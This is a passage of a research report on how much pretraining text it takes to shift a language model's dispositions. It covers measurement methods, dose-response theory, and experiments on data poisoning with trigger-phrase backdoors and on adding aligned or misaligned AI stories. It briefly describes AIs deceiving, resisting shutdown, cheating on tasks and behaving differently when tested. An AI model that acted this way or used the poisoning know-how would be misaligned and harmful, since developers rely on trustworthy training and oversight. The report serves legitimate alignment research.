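# How much pretraining data it takes to change a language model's dispositions

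## Doses, dispositions and how each is measured

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, its corpus. In the process it learns facts and grammar, but also tendencies, such as flattering the person asking, recommending one car maker over another, or playing an artificial intelligence as obedient or as scheming. A disposition is a tendency that holds across many prompts, and a dose is the amount of text of a given kind in the corpus. This report is about how far a disposition moves when the dose changes.

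Developers need to know how much data it takes so they can decide whether to add text or filter it out. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built one corpus by removing text about AI and others by adding more. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, while the additions came to about 1%. If a small addition has the same effect as a large removal, a developer would rather add. But if a few hundred stray documents can do damage, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Developers also produce more and more of the text themselves, which lets them choose how much of almost anything to include. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six fully open models, describes a pretraining corpus with about 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text.

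### The stages of training

Models read text as tokens, units about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. A document is one continuous text, such as a web page or a story.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. In *K2-Horizon*, it starts from untrained parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and uses web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The largest model trains on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion. Midtraining still trains the model to predict the next token, but on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with longer documents and more worked reasoning. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The model learns to imitate demonstrations, and it acts in test environments where a program scores the outcome and training reinforces whatever succeeded.

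A base model is a language model before post-training. It continues text, and it will play a character if the prompt sets one up. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows in a given role, such as an AI assistant.

Training stages overlap. The K2 Team put instruction-following examples into pretraining and records of AI agents at work into midtraining. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining to train their models on the test's format. A base model is still the best place to look for the effects of pretraining, but researchers often can't get one. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared the tasks that 20 models chose to work on, but without base models it could not distinguish preferences that came from pretraining from those that came later.

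### Stating a dose

The two basic units are count, the absolute number of documents or tokens of a kind, and share, that number divided by the whole corpus. Converting between them takes one multiplication and one division. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents averaging about 1,680 tokens in corpora of different sizes:

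- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the corpus for their largest model
- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the corpus for their smallest

The count is the same and the shares differ by a factor of about 22.

Both corpora are small by commercial standards. They follow the "Chinchilla" rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which gets the most out of a fixed training budget. Recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 3,000 per parameter, or 22 trillion tokens in total. The equivalent of the 250-document dose in that corpus is still 250 documents if the count is held fixed, but about 21,000 if the 0.00016% share is held fixed. Every forecast from a small experiment to a large model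 depends on this choice, which is often left unstated.

Ten passes over a billion tokens and one pass over ten billion give the same effective dose, but the second contains ten times as much distinct text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) sets a good example with corpus tables that list each source's raw tokens, number of passes, effective tokens after repetition, and share. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), every dose for a given pair of companies came from the same 40 short texts. The largest dose was about 52 million tokens, so if each text was a hundred tokens long, the model was trained on each one about 13,000 times. Tice and colleagues instead generated about 2,800 different documents for each of 2,671 scenarios. An experiment that repeats a few texts cannot show what a varied dose of the same size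 would do.

The position of the text in training also matters, and its percentage share depends on which part of training it is measured against. In one set of runs, Tice and colleagues inserted 500 million tokens late in training. That text made up 1% of midtraining when it was spread throughout the stage, and half of a final stretch of a billion tokens when it was concentrated there. In both cases, it was about 0.09% of all 550 billion training tokens.

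### Measuring a disposition

A disposition is what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) distinguishes propensity from capability in this way, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes among propensities biases, stylistic preferences, personality-like traits and value alignment. Five kinds of measurement recur in the literature.

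The easiest measure to run is forced choice. Tice and colleagues used 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The score is the rate of misaligned picks, averaged over eight formats that vary the wording slightly and swap the order of the options. This gives a clear score from thousands of items, provided the model can handle the format. Small models often can't, as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) found with questions about language.

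Forced choice also hides indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two values matters more. The models did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the values it stated and the choices it made in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once it could decline to rank the values. When the models could decline in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them. In a dose experiment, a small dose may sway a model that was indifferent, and the score will look the same as if a firm preference had reversed.

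Researchers can measure a disposition without asking the model anything, by comparing the likelihoods it assigns to two completions that differ in one respect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* did this with sentences favouring Boeing over Airbus, or the reverse, using 20 held-out pairs for each pair of companies. The method works on any base model, however small. But likelihoods depend on everything about a sentence, including awkward style, and the model may never write either completion unprompted. For brand preference these problems seem modest, since *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that likelihoods and sampled answers mostly agreed within a few points. However, asking a model to "name" a brand gave different results from asking it to "recommend" one, even in base models.

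Free-form answers are closer to ordinary use. The model responds in its own words, and a second model, the judge, scores the text against a rubric. The result depends on the judge, whose reliability varies by trait. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the judge's agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.88 for abusive content but only 0.61 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Repeating the scoring doesn't help much. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judge models that gave highly repeatable scores, but even the better one correlated with human ratings at just 0.34.

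Agentic tasks give the model tools and a job, then record what it does, such as whether it cheats on a coding problem that has no honest solution. These tests are the most realistic and the hardest to use here. Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for them, and most controlled pretraining uses models of that size or smaller. Stronger models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

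Persona vectors look inside the model instead. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a character trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, computed them like this. They prompted the model to write as, for example, an evil character and as a harmless one. A judge discarded incoherent answers and those that missed the trait. They averaged the activations over each remaining set and subtracted:

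vector = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite

For base models, which don't reliably follow instructions, they replaced the instruction with a description of a character named Alex and let the model continue the story. Adding the vector to the activations pushes the model's writing toward the trait. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor a trait without waiting for it to appear in answers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

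A usable vector shows that the model represents a trait, but not that it acts on it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining, when the model could seldom produce the trait on request. The method needs fluent text and a competent judge, so it may miss even earlier stages. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in two post-trained models and found two more limits. One model refused to write the evil examples, so there was nothing to average. Adding the vector also barely changed traits that the models already showed strongly, such as resourcefulness.

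Prompt wording affects every measure that relies on a prompt. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models, varying both the persona in the prompt and details that should not matter, such as whether the answer options ran 1 to 5 or A to E. For a substantial share of questions, the irrelevant details explained more of the variation than the persona did. Scenario decisions seem less sensitive to wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found them highly stable under rewording, and self-report questions only moderately so. Using identical prompts at every dose removes only part of the problem, because wording can change the size of an effect as well as the starting level. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured one sycophancy effect at 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 percentage points depending on the phrasing.

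I would worry more about resemblance between the test and the training text.

 

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same amount about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training. On the multiple-choice scenarios that had inspired the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the two copies trained on documents about AI scored alike, and on agentic tasks the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. Whether the dose had a measurable effect therefore depended on the test. Tice and colleagues partly guarded against this by generating no documents for 1,503 of their questions.

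### Response curves

A response curve plots the measured disposition against the dose, with everything else held fixed. Its slope is the change in the disposition for each added unit of text. The threshold is the dose below which no effect shows, and saturation is the point above which more text has no further effect. Souly and colleagues found that 100 planted documents failed and 250 succeeded, which shows only that the threshold lies between those counts.

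*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports a company-preference experiment with doses of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. In the smallest base model, with 65 million parameters, the preference score was 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 points higher than in an undosed model, and was still rising at the highest dose. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, it was 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points higher, which looks like saturation from the middle dose onward.

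Much of the apparent difference between the models comes from measuring dose as a share of the training data instead of a count of planted tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a given share meant twenty times as much planted text in the largest model as in the smallest. The smallest model's upper two doses were about 260,000 and 2.6 million tokens, and they produced gains of 9.5 and 18.6 points. The largest model's lower two doses were about 520,000 and 5.2 million tokens, and they produced gains of 11.2 and 18.7 points. The close match may be partly luck, because there were so few test items.

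Most experiments have fewer points than this, often just one dose and a comparison without it. Take an invented case. A model recommends a certain bicycle brand in 10% of its answers, and in 30% after a developer adds 1,000 documents praising it. At least three curves pass through those two points:

| Documents added | Straight line | Threshold at 800 | Saturation by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
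| 100 | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 250 | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| 500 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 30% | 30% |

If the developer deleted half of the documents, the effect would halve in the linear case, disappear in the threshold case, and stay the same in the early-saturation case. Training a third model with 500 documents would show which case applies.

A test can distinguish a straight-line relationship from a threshold only if it is precise enough. Suppose the relationship is a straight line and the developer tries 250 documents, which raise the rate from 10% to 15%. With 100 independent questions per model, the 95% margin on that difference is about 9 points either way, so the developer detects no effect and reports a threshold that doesn't exist. With 2,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 2 points and the effect is clear. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024)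 gives a formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that a test of a given size will reliably catch. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Questions also have to be independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much the score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from only 10. Similarly, a thousand questions about AI misbehaviour derived from a handful of essays may provide less information than a thousand independent questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes the score on one fixed set of questions from the expected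 score on all similar questions. Claims about dispositions are nearly always about the expected score, which needs wider error bars.

Asking more questions does not reduce the randomness of training itself. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in the seed yield somewhat different models. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) contains an example of a false response curve. With one seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the fine-tuning set grew, and one of the steps was statistically significant. But when averaged over fresh seeds, the score stayed at about 0.040 for every size.

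Large effects are safer to trust when a study trains only a few seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the large gains held across three pretraining seeds, while a small one changed sign. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated that, in fine-tuning, confirming an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per condition, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Souly and colleagues trained three seeds per setting. Tice and colleagues trained one, and each run took about 20,000 H100 hours. If pretraining results varied as much between seeds as those fine-tuning results did, comparing two doses at 11 seeds each would take about 440,000 H100 hours.

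## What theory predicts about the shape of the curve

Experiments test so few doses that researchers must estimate the rest of the response curve from assumptions about how training works. Most existing theory concerns facts or general language quality rather than dispositions. Its predictions differ most at small doses, where developers most need an answer.

### A learner that only counts

Imagine a learner that reproduces frequencies and does nothing else. A prompt has two possible continuations, A and B. The corpus holds n added documents that continue with A and m natural documents that continue with B. Training minimises the total loss, the penalty for assigning low probability to what actually comes next. If p is the probability the learner gives to A, then

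loss = −n log p − m log(1 − p)

and the minimum lies at

p = n / (n + m)

The learned rate is A's share of the relevant documents. Documents about anything else drop out.

| Natural documents against (m) | n = 250 | n = 2,500 | n = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 100,000 | about 0.25% | 2.4% | 20% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not forecasts for a real model. They show how the same formula can produce very different-looking experimental results, depending on the number of opposing documents. With 100,000 opposing documents, the curve is close to a straight line over most of the table. With 1,000 it bends and flattens, and with none it is saturated from the start.

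If the corpus grows tenfold and nothing in it competes with the added text, m stays at zero and the same 250 documents have the same effect, so the number of added documents is what matters. If the competing text grows with the corpus, m rises tenfold and n has to rise tenfold too, so the effect depends on the added text's share of the corpus. A nonsense trigger phrase has no competing text, which fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents worked at every model size they tried. For political leanings, the competing text probably does grow with the corpus, because a larger web crawl contains more political writing. The same is probably true for the behaviour of AI characters in fiction.

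The counting learner is clearly too simple when m is zero. A single document would take it to 100%, but 100 planted documents were not enough in those poisoning experiments. Real training takes small steps from the network's current state, so a few documents may not change it enough. The number of exposures needed could be independent of the size of the corpus, in which case the effect would still depend on the count, but with something like a threshold.

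### How closely real models count

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

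For a more direct test, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong answers. When a single false rule generated all the errors and each answer appeared equally often, models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters assigned the right answer between 49.3% and 50.7% of the probability. Counting how often each answer appeared would predict this even split, so the right answer gained no advantage from being true.

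Random errors had less effect. With one, two or four of them per problem, an 86-million-parameter model assigned the right answer probabilities of 56%, 45% and 36%, while counting answers would predict 50%, 33% and 20%. So a thousand documents that disagree with each other may have less influence than a thousand that agree. If that holds outside mathematics, synthetic stories that portray AI consistently could have more effect than their share of the data suggests, because the natural text they compete with is inconsistent.

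The same experiments show that the choice of test can change the shape of the curve. When 60% of the answers followed the false rule, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability in 72% of problems. At 80%, it did so in 90% of problems. A perfect counting learner would always favor the majority answer, so the share of problems in which it favored the false answer would jump from 0% to 100% as false answers passed half of the data. A forced-choice test that records only the likelier option can therefore show a threshold even when the underlying probabilities change linearly. Sampling many answers from the same model would show the linear change.

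Counting also predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a five-dose experiment in which models continued training on invented biographies that paired some cues more often with one candidate than another. In all nine runs, preference for the candidate paired more often with the cue rose with the imbalance. But at the same doses, the average slope was about ten times as steep for a Ministral model (0.531) as for a Llama model (0.054).

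It is also often unclear which documents belong in m. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on pairs of statements that shared most of their wording but had different endings. One kind outnumbered the other by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. Given a prompt with the rarer wording, a learner that counted exact matches would never produce the common ending, because the rarer wording never preceded it. The models did produce it, at a rate that rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, so each tenfold increase in the ratio added the same amount of error. Larger models made the mistake more often. Text on neighbouring subjects therefore also affects what a model learns, and its effect grows slowly over a very wide range of ratios instead of levelling off at a modest one.

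### A small push on a trained model

A network answers every prompt with the same parameters, so training it on text about one subject can change its answers about another. For small amounts of text, we can use calculus to predict the change.

Let θ stand for all the parameters, and θ₀ for the values that minimise the loss on the ordinary corpus. Replace a share ε of that corpus with new text. The loss becomes

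L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_new(θ)

At θ₀ the clean loss is at the bottom of a bowl, so its slope is zero. A small move δ away from the bottom gives it a slope of Hδ. Here H, the Hessian, is a matrix of curvatures: it records how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The new text generally does have a slope at θ₀, and g is that slope. The new minimum is where the two slopes cancel:

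Hδ + εg ≈ 0, so δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

The parameters move in a direction that lowers the loss on the new text. They move a long way in directions where the loss on ordinary text has low curvature, and hardly at all where the curvature is high.

Now take any smooth score f for a behaviour, such as the probability of an obedient answer. Its change is its own slope, ∇f, times the move:

change in f ≈ −ε × ∇fᵀH⁻¹g

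That is proportional to ε, so twice the dose gives twice the shift. The loss on clean text is an exception. Its slope at θ₀ is zero, which leaves only the curvature term:

rise in clean loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ = ½ ε² × gᵀH⁻¹g

Doubling the share of replaced documents quadruples the increase in clean loss, but the increase is still tiny. Suppose the counting learner gives answer A 10% of the time, and a developer replaces 1% of the relevant documents with documents that all continue with A. The formula predicts that the learner will then give A 10.9% of the time, or 11.8% if the developer replaces 2%, and counting gives the same results. The clean loss rises by only about 0.00045 natural-log units per prediction in the first case and 0.0018 in the second. A developer who monitored only general quality could easily miss a shift in a disposition.

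The formula fails when ordinary text has no bearing on the behaviour. If a trigger phrase never occurs in the clean corpus, the clean loss is flat in the directions that govern what follows the phrase, so H has no inverse. The first-order theory, which is stated in terms of shares, therefore fails in the same case, m = 0, in which share is irrelevant in the counting model.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives the same derivation for a single training example, whose weight is one divided by the number of examples. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Most practical methods for tracing behaviour back to training documents are based on them. To first order, deleting a document has an equal and opposite effect to adding it, so any difference in size between the two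 effects must come from a bend in the curve. Under this approximation, a developer choosing between adding good text and filtering out bad text would need only the influence per document of each.

The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training reaches it. Language models violate both assumptions, because large networks have many equally good settings and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual repair, which is to ask instead how the model would move if training pushed it towards one example while penalising changes to its existing predictions and parameters. The answer still holds only for small changes, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* predicts that it will miss the formation of complex new circuits and wholesale reorganisations of what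 a model represents. The straight-line prediction would be wrong if dispositions change in that way.

### Damage to general quality

The prediction that clean loss rises with the square of the dose is testable, and it fails. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with varying shares of poison. The poison consisted of chat exchanges in which the user's message contained a trigger, one unusual character repeated ten times, and the reply was either gibberish or French. They compared each model with a clean one at the same point in training and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) The results fit a power law:

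rise in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number. It was near 1 early in training, then gradually fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. Extrapolation depends heavily on its value, because cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage 10,000-fold if a is 2, 100-fold if a is 1, and only 10-fold if a is one half.

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth model does not generically produce a fractional exponent. They assume that the losses are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near θ₀, and that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction there. By the implicit function theorem, the minimum then moves along an analytic path as ε grows, so the clean loss along that path is a power series in whole-number powers of ε. The linear term vanishes because θ₀ minimises the clean loss, which leaves ε² as the leading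 term. A truly fractional exponent therefore means that one of the assumptions is false.

Their remedy is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. Suppose the learner caps the weight of any example at a level τ. A low cap throws away real signal, an error that shrinks like τ^−β as the cap rises. A high cap lets the poison in, with an influence that grows like ετ^γ. The best compromise raises the cap as the poison gets rarer, and at that compromise both errors scale as ε^(β/(β+γ)). Loss goes as the square of the error, so

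a = 2β / (β + γ)

With β = 3 and γ = 1, a is 1.5. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as the cap in a language model, because the model learns the steep directions quickly and doesn't finish learning the flat ones. They measured the curvature of one 168-million-parameter model and found the heavy tail that their argument requires.

In the simplified model behind this proof, much as in the counting learner, the effect of poison depends on how much data each parameter gets. If every parameter gets plenty of clean data, the poison is spread thinly over all of them. If each gets only a few examples, a single poisoned one can overwhelm the parameter it affects, and ε only determines how many parameters this happens to. For one setting of the tail, the exponent is 1 in the data-rich case and one half in the data-poor case.

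The theory applies less directly to actual language models. The fractional exponent appears when training time lengthens as the poison share falls, but the experiments compared all shares at equal training times. At a fixed time, the theory reduces to an ε term plus an ε² term. Over a narrow range of doses, this sum can look like a power of ε between 1 and 2 even without heavy tails. It cannot look like a power below 1 if both terms are positive, so the exponent's drift towards 0 in the small models still has no convincing explanation. Halder and colleagues present the application to language models as a hypothesis.

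These experiments measured general quality on ordinary text, not preferences, values or personas, so their exponents do not transfer directly to dispositions. If the capping mechanism were right, a disposition would be proportional to the shift in the parameters rather than to its square, so its exponent would be a/2. With a at 1.5, a hundredfold smaller dose would shrink the disposition's shift by a factor of only about 32, so small doses would have more effect than scaling down proportionally from larger ones would suggest.

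### Thresholds in learning facts

The best evidence for sharp thresholds comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues' *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed the biographies into educational web text. Then they trained models from scratch for 32 billion tokens and asked them to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

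A 70-million-parameter model with 320,000 biographies learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and improved steadily above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy up to 30% and 80% accuracy at 40%. The loss also changed abruptly, so the jump in accuracy was not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong.

More exposure did not raise accuracy at low shares, so the number of exposures alone does not determine the result here. With biographies at a 20% share of the data, Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy remained near zero.

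One explanation for the jump is that a model can store only a limited amount of information, roughly two bits per parameter, so biographies and web text compete for space. Using a bit to store a biography lowers the loss in proportion to how often that fact appears. Using a bit for web text lowers the loss by less as the model grows, because larger models have already learned the most useful patterns. A small model therefore gains more from web text and stores none of the biographies. Above a certain size, a model gains more from storing biographies, and because they are all equally common, they all become worth storing at the same size.

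If loss on web text falls with model size M as M^−α, the theory gives the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.152, compared with a predicted 1.283. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer.

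A threshold that depends on share could therefore look almost like a fixed count. If developers also train the larger model on ten times as many tokens, the number of exposures it needs falls by only about 30%, from 100 to roughly 70. This estimate is rough, because the theory assumes training long enough for storage to be the only constraint, but it suggests that a near-constant count wouldn't prove that share is irrelevant.

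A dose of data can have little effect if it is spread over too many facts. In the 410-million-parameter model, discarding half of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, raised accuracy over the whole set from near zero to 37%. When 62.5% were kept, the frequency of each biography fell back below the threshold, and accuracy collapsed again.

### From facts to dispositions

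Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump for one skill, calculating the slope between two points, but they did not test dispositions. There are good reasons to expect dispositions to behave differently.

Biographical facts are arbitrary. Knowing where one person was born does not help to predict where another was, so each fact must appear often enough on its own for the model to store it. By contrast, every document that displays a disposition can strengthen the same few internal features, so the relevant frequency is the total across all those documents. At a 30% share of the mixture, each of the 320,000 biographies accounted for about a millionth of the training tokens. Text expressing one disposition at 0.1% of a corpus would be a thousand times more common. Only some of its tokens depend on the disposition, but the difference is so large that if a dose of that size failed, lack of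 storage would be an unlikely reason. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found persona vectors in the first 0.22% of pretraining, which suggests that the features may also form early.

Variety should also smooth the curve. The biographies crossed their threshold together because they were equally common and hard. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in mixed material, where each piece has its own threshold. A disposition score averaged over thousands of scenarios is mixed in the same way, and many small steps at different doses add up to a slope. Even for facts, the boundary is blurry. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding relevant documents consistently helped but did not guarantee learning, and that removing them did not always prevent it.

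A smooth curve is therefore the more reasonable default for a general disposition that some of the corpus already shows and some doesn't. The curve would start roughly straight and bend as the added text begins to outweigh the text that shows other dispositions. A threshold is more plausible for a narrow behaviour tied to a rare cue, or for one that depends on knowledge the model is too small to hold.

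Some evidence suggests that a model can stop repeating a specific detail during training but keep the general impression that detail gave. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models trained on Facebook posts that falsely put the number of people charged with deliberately starting fires at 183 instead of 24. The models repeated the false number in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. Over the same period, their wrong answers that the count exceeded 50 or 100 rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Much of this tendency did not come from the false posts, since models trained on neutral posts gave 68 wrong answers out of 96, only 18 fewer.

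## Pretraining with more or less text about AI systems

Web text already contains both well-behaved and badly behaved AI characters, so how a model plays an AI is the kind of general disposition that seemed most likely to have a smooth response curve. The main evidence comes from Tice and colleagues. Each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, and they tried few doses, so most of the curve is still unmeasured.

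### Self-fulfilling misalignment

By the time post-training teaches a model that it is an AI assistant, the model has already been trained on a lot of text about AIs, including film plots, news stories and essays by people who worry about AI. If much of this text shows AIs deceiving people or resisting shutdown, the model may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and then do it. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment and is usually attributed to Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025).

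Some readers answered that a capable AI would work out deception for itself, whatever its developers filtered. Turner replied that text claiming that AIs deceive may strengthen a model's own tendency to deceive, which is separate from whether it knows about deception. Fine-tuning trained models on such documents had already produced some evidence of this effect. Turner wanted to know if the effect would stay strong when the same text made up only a small part of a pretraining corpus. In *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner told Transformer that the danger was still "pretty hypothetical".

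AI Futures Project's *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling* argues that one more story would have almost no effect, because there are already thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones, and millions about good or bad people. In terms of the counting learner, m is already large. Turner agrees that pessimists should keep publishing and that developers should clean the training data if the effect turns out to matter. However, the argument about dose only addresses adding one document, while a developer can remove or add millions.

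### How much text about AI a corpus contains

Tice and colleagues flagged 9.30% of pretraining data and 7.88% of midtraining data, but these figures are rough and best read as upper limits. Their filter searched for keywords. Some, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "transformer", were enough to flag a document on their own, while "robot" counted only alongside a word like "dangerous". The researchers wanted to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. To do so, they accepted many false positives, which presumably include text about electrical transformers.

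Text in which an AI speaks in the first person is much rarer. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched four training corpora for sentences in which an AI describes its own mind. The standard denial of consciousness almost never appeared in the pretraining text but was common in the small sets of example dialogues used for post-training.

So it is hard to say how many natural documents, m, compete with a synthetic story about an obedient AI. If every document the filter flagged competes, m is nearly a tenth of the corpus. But m could be tiny if only documents about an AI facing a comparable choice compete, and then a modest number of added documents would far outnumber them.

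### Four models

Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on the ordinary corpus. For another, they removed everything the filter flagged and replaced it with repeats of documents that had passed. They trained two more on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic text, which described misaligned AIs for one model and aligned AIs for the other.

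Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the test's forced-choice scenarios, drawing on a set of essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI risk. Other models then used these scenarios to write the synthetic text, which consisted of research papers, news articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faced a similar situation, chose one of the options, and had reasons for rejecting the other. The test's other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

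| Model | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | none | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned text added | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned text added | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% |

The 1% share amounted to about 2,800 documents, or 2 million tokens, per scenario. That is eleven times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. The scenarios also overlap heavily, since many are about deception, shutdown or gaining power. A developer who wants to shift a single narrow behaviour might need less than 5.5 billion tokens in total, but the experiment did not test one scenario alone.

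The effect was also narrower than a general improvement in character. On a personality test, the aligned text lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but made little difference to the Big Five traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

### Adding good text, adding bad text, removing text

Filtering removed roughly 50 billion tokens and lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents lowered it by 36 points, making adding about 23 times as effective per token as removing. Tice and colleagues conclude that a developer gains more from adding good examples than from removing bad ones, which seems right as practical advice. Filtering on top of adding the aligned documents helped only slightly, lowering the rate from 9% to 4%, and that gain largely disappeared after post-training.

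The comparison is a weaker measure of how much harm natural text about bad AIs does. Much of what the filter removed had nothing to do with how an AI behaves, and it removed favourable portrayals along with hostile ones. The filtered model was trained on almost no text showing an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the aligned documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

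Part of the filtering effect may also come from the test format. Small models tend to favour the first option, and the unfiltered model had the strongest such bias. Answers chosen by position score 50% when averaged over both orders. If the unfiltered model picked the first option 60% of the time because of this bias alone, that would account for about 4 of the 14 points. The rate would have to be about 86% to explain the whole gap, but on most prompts it was between 40% and 60%.

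The other, stranger asymmetry is that the same amount of text lowered misalignment by 36 points when the documents were aligned but raised it by only 6 when they were misaligned, and didn't raise it at all on the held-out questions. The starting rate was near the middle of the scale, so lack of room can't explain the difference. A learner that simply counted documents wouldn't behave this way either. For its rate to fall from 45% to 9%, the aligned documents would have to outweigh the natural ones by almost four to one. An equal weight of misaligned documents would then raise the rate to about 89%, rather than the 51% observed.

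Most of the asymmetry disappears when the synthetic text comes late in training. In other runs, Tice and colleagues started from the unfiltered model and added only the late portion of synthetic text, 500 million tokens, either spread through midtraining or concentrated at the very end.

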